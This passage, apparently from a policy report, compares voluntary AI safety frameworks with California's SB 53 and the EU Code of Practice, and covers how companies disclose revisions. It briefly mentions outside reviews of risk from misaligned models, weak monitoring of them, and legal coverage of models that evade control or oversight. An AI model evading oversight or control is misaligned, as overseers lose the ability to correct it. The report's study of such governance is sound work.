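| Risks covered | "The range of risks associated with AI systems" | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Trigger | None | Capability thresholds; for a required delay, also the position of competitors | High and Critical thresholds |
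| Required response | Apply the organization's own policies | Keep up listed protections; delay in two situations | Adequate safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical |
| Disclosure | Governance policies and, "where appropriate", privacy policies | The policy, the Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, the last two with redactions | The framework itself; OpenAI also publishes safety information on major models |
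| Privacy | Personal data, user prompts and outputs | Not covered, except as a reason for redactions | Not covered |
| Staff training | Staff should know their duties and the risk management practices | No training rule, but staff receive Risk Reports and can report breaches anonymously | No equivalent rule; OpenAI described its training to the OECD |
| Updates | "Regularly" | No fixed interval; Anthropic publishes each version by its effective date, with a list of changes | Latest version from April 2025, with a rewrite under way |
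| Outside checking | None | Roughly yearly third-party review of procedures; expert review of some Risk Reports | OpenAI consults outside experts |

On catastrophic risk, both frameworks are far more specific than action 5. They name the dangerous abilities, attach measures to them and identify the people who decide. Specific promises also make lapses visible. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days past the three-month interval in its policy. If the policy had only required tests "regularly", nobody could have called these late. It is less encouraging that Anthropic found the lapse itself, and that its new policy extended the interval to six months, a change the company said would avoid rushed testing.

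Action 5 covers more everyday harms than the RSP does. A company could follow the RSP fully and still keep users' medical questions indefinitely, or sell a system that discriminates against job applicants. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. It handles many other problems through its Usage Policy, the rules for its customers. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new section on deceptive campaigns, after state media outlets and commercial firms had used Anthropic's models to run networks of fake accounts. It also clarified the requirements for uses in health and finance. The RSP also has no specific threshold for offensive cyber capabilities, though Anthropic assesses them in a separate document that it wrote to comply with the law.

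Action 5 covers all of these policies, so a developer that publishes only a frontier safety framework has met just part of it. For a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, action 5 mainly widens the range of policies expected. It adds little guidance on how to manage any particular risk.

### Outside assessments

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. The lowest score was 8% and the highest was about a third. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score just over half. So most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, but they would still fall well short of SaferAI's standard.

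The percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, and they measure written commitments rather than conduct, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy. The study also predates version 3 of the RSP. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on both their conduct and their written commitments in its AI Safety Index, most recently issued in summer 2026.

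Reviewers with access to a company's private evidence can learn things that scoring its published documents cannot reveal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was the same, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

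METR found a similar problem with Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

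*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated AI research. The RSP counts the threshold as met if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, probably because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

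As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But they make the RSP hard to apply, because its rules on external review and delay depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model. The first rule on delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the announcement may have met half of that rule's condition. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and outsiders have little way to judge what evidence Anthropic holds.

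## Laws that require published safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them at will. California and the EU now require the largest developers to have such a framework and can penalise those that don't comply.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the first US state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators noted in the act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but judged their reporting too inconsistent to protect the public.

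*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies can check whether they meet these numerical thresholds, which the G7's term "advanced AI systems" lacks.

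A covered company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Action 5 has equivalents for all of these verbs except "comply with". The framework must describe how the company approaches:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
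- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that it carries out these processes
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

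The framework only has to address catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Within these limits, the company decides the substance of its framework. It has to explain how it sets its thresholds, but the act doesn't prescribe any.

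The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a compliant framework, making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is a far smaller share. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so a researcher who notices a company breaking its framework can't take it to court under the act. Employees who work on critical safety risks may be more useful for enforcement because they can see what outsiders can't, and the act protects them from retaliation if they report violations to the Attorney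 General. From 1 January 2027, the state must publish summaries of incidents and employee reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission says these providers are a small number of companies with the most advanced models. The Act states the duties only briefly, so the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the detail. This code is separate from the G7's Code.

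Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic said in July 2025 that they would sign, while Meta refused, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025).

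Signatories must adopt a Safety and Security Framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, says signatories must send each update within five business days. They also give the AI Office a report on each covered model. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. On public disclosure, the EU system is therefore weaker than action 5, which includes disclosure in its basic request. But the AI Office can read the full text and ask questions about it, which nobody at the OECD does.

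The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected breach, and whistleblowers can use a confidential channel.

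So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their practices in response.

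The Commission may not be able to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three civil society groups argued in an open letter, summarized by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want it to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

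### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second framework to meet legal requirements, although they could have adapted their voluntary ones. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first such plan from a major AI company. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework.

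| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Added in the legal document | Risk tiers for cyberattacks; nuclear and radiological threats; harmful manipulation | Nuclear and radiological threats; harmful manipulation; a wider range of loss-of-control risks; incident response |
| Found in the voluntary policy | Recommendations for the whole industry; two situations in which Anthropic would delay | Coverage that doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds; a rule for adjusting safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model |

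The legal documents cover more kinds of risk, though sometimes in little detail. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as a systemic risk but sets no capability levels for it. It argues that monitoring a model in use works better for this risk than testing beforehand. Its highest tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also states that OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for compliance in California and that the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for the EU. But it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment.

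Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework as its document for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The penalty for breaking one's own framework therefore probably applies only to the Frontier Compliance Framework. The ban on misleading statements is broader, since it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could still violate that ban by falsely claiming to have followed the RSP.

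When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". The word is accurate because the act lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

The penalty may also encourage companies to draft cautiously, since they are less likely to breach a document that promises little. OpenAI's legal document says only that it "may" seek input from external experts. Zhu found that Anthropic's plans for security audits became less detailed when they moved from the RSP to the compliance framework in 2026. The earlier text described sample-based audits and tests by renowned outside experts, while the later one says that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The law can now enforce the commitment, but a breach would be harder to prove. These two examples don't show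 that the law caused the vagueness, and the law limits it by requiring companies to address all ten topics.

### How companies explain their revisions

Action 5 asks for policies to be "regularly updated" but doesn't ask companies to explain the changes. A company could update its policy every month and still leave readers unable to tell what had changed. Zhu set out to measure this problem.

Zhu gathered 43 public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including files that a company had replaced without a new version number. Seven developers had revised their frameworks, which gave nineteen pairs of successive versions. For the main analysis, Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of these pairs and counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Zhu assessed whether someone reading only the company's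 account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

xAI had published no account of its four revisions, so the main results come from the other eight pairs, by six developers. They contained 392 material changes:

- The companies' accounts did not mention 118 of them (30%), even in general terms.
- For another 134 (34%), the account identified the general topic but not the substance or direction of the change.
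- Together these make 252 changes, or 64%, that a reader could not properly identify.

Microsoft's February 2026 revision is a good example of the middle group. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it said only that it was "adjusting" the schedule to match regulatory obligations. Both schedules would count as "regularly" under action 5. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access to its models, and did not include this among the twelve items in its changelog. Meta was more open about its change, stating plainly that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

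Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of material changes to the frameworks across the twelve traced pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Readers could not properly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. This difference comes mainly from how clearly companies described the changes. They left out 33% of the weakening changes altogether and 30% of the strengthening ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

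The figures depend on judgement, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the independent checks. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, their overall rates were similar to Zhu's, but they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the 64% to 49%. The eight pairs leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. The study therefore doesn't give a rate for all revisions, and it found Anthropic's more recent practice to be much better than the 64% suggests. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, which ended its unconditional pledge.

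Both laws improve on "regularly", but neither would fully solve the problem. SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification. The EU Code of Practice requires an assessment at least every twelve months and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy these rules with a general description of the change. For example, in March 2026 Anthropic reported that it had revised the risk tiers in its compliance framework to match its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can tell from this that the tiers changed, but not whether they became stricter. They also couldn't find out by comparing versions, because Anthropic had removed the three earlier ones from its site by the time Zhu collected the documents.

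Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would take little work for a company that already knows what it changed. A redline alone is less helpful because it shows punctuation fixes as prominently as deleted commitments.

### What remains for action 5

The best case for action 5 is that it covers much more than the laws do. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with $100 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents but doesn't have to publish a framework. Frameworks also don't have to address everyday harms, such as careless handling of users' data. Action 5 calls for policies on these risks too, from developers of any size, including in countries with no law on frontier AI. European data protection law and other parts of the AI Act already address some of these risks, so action 5 adds more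 outside the EU.

Action 5 could also help align reporting across countries. Under SB 53, companies must describe how they use international standards and industry best practice, so a company could cite the Code in its published framework. If the company promised there to follow Action 5, breaking the promise might violate Californian law. OpenAI, however, has already written a single document for both California and the EU. The document cites ISO/IEC 42001, the US risk management framework and METR's work as influences, but not the Code.

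The argument against the OECD's voluntary reporting scheme is that the companies with the most powerful models now describe the same procedures again for the OECD, which doesn't verify them. Writing a third description takes staff time and may lead readers to think the procedures have had an additional check. The scheme has also missed some of the most important companies. xAI has never appeared on the OECD's register, but it published a new version of its safety framework two days before SB 53 took effect.

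The critics are right that action 5 adds little to what the new laws require of the largest developers on catastrophic risks. Its wider coverage helps only where organizations choose to take part. The OECD could make the reports more useful by asking each company to list the policies it has weakened since its last report, which neither law requires.
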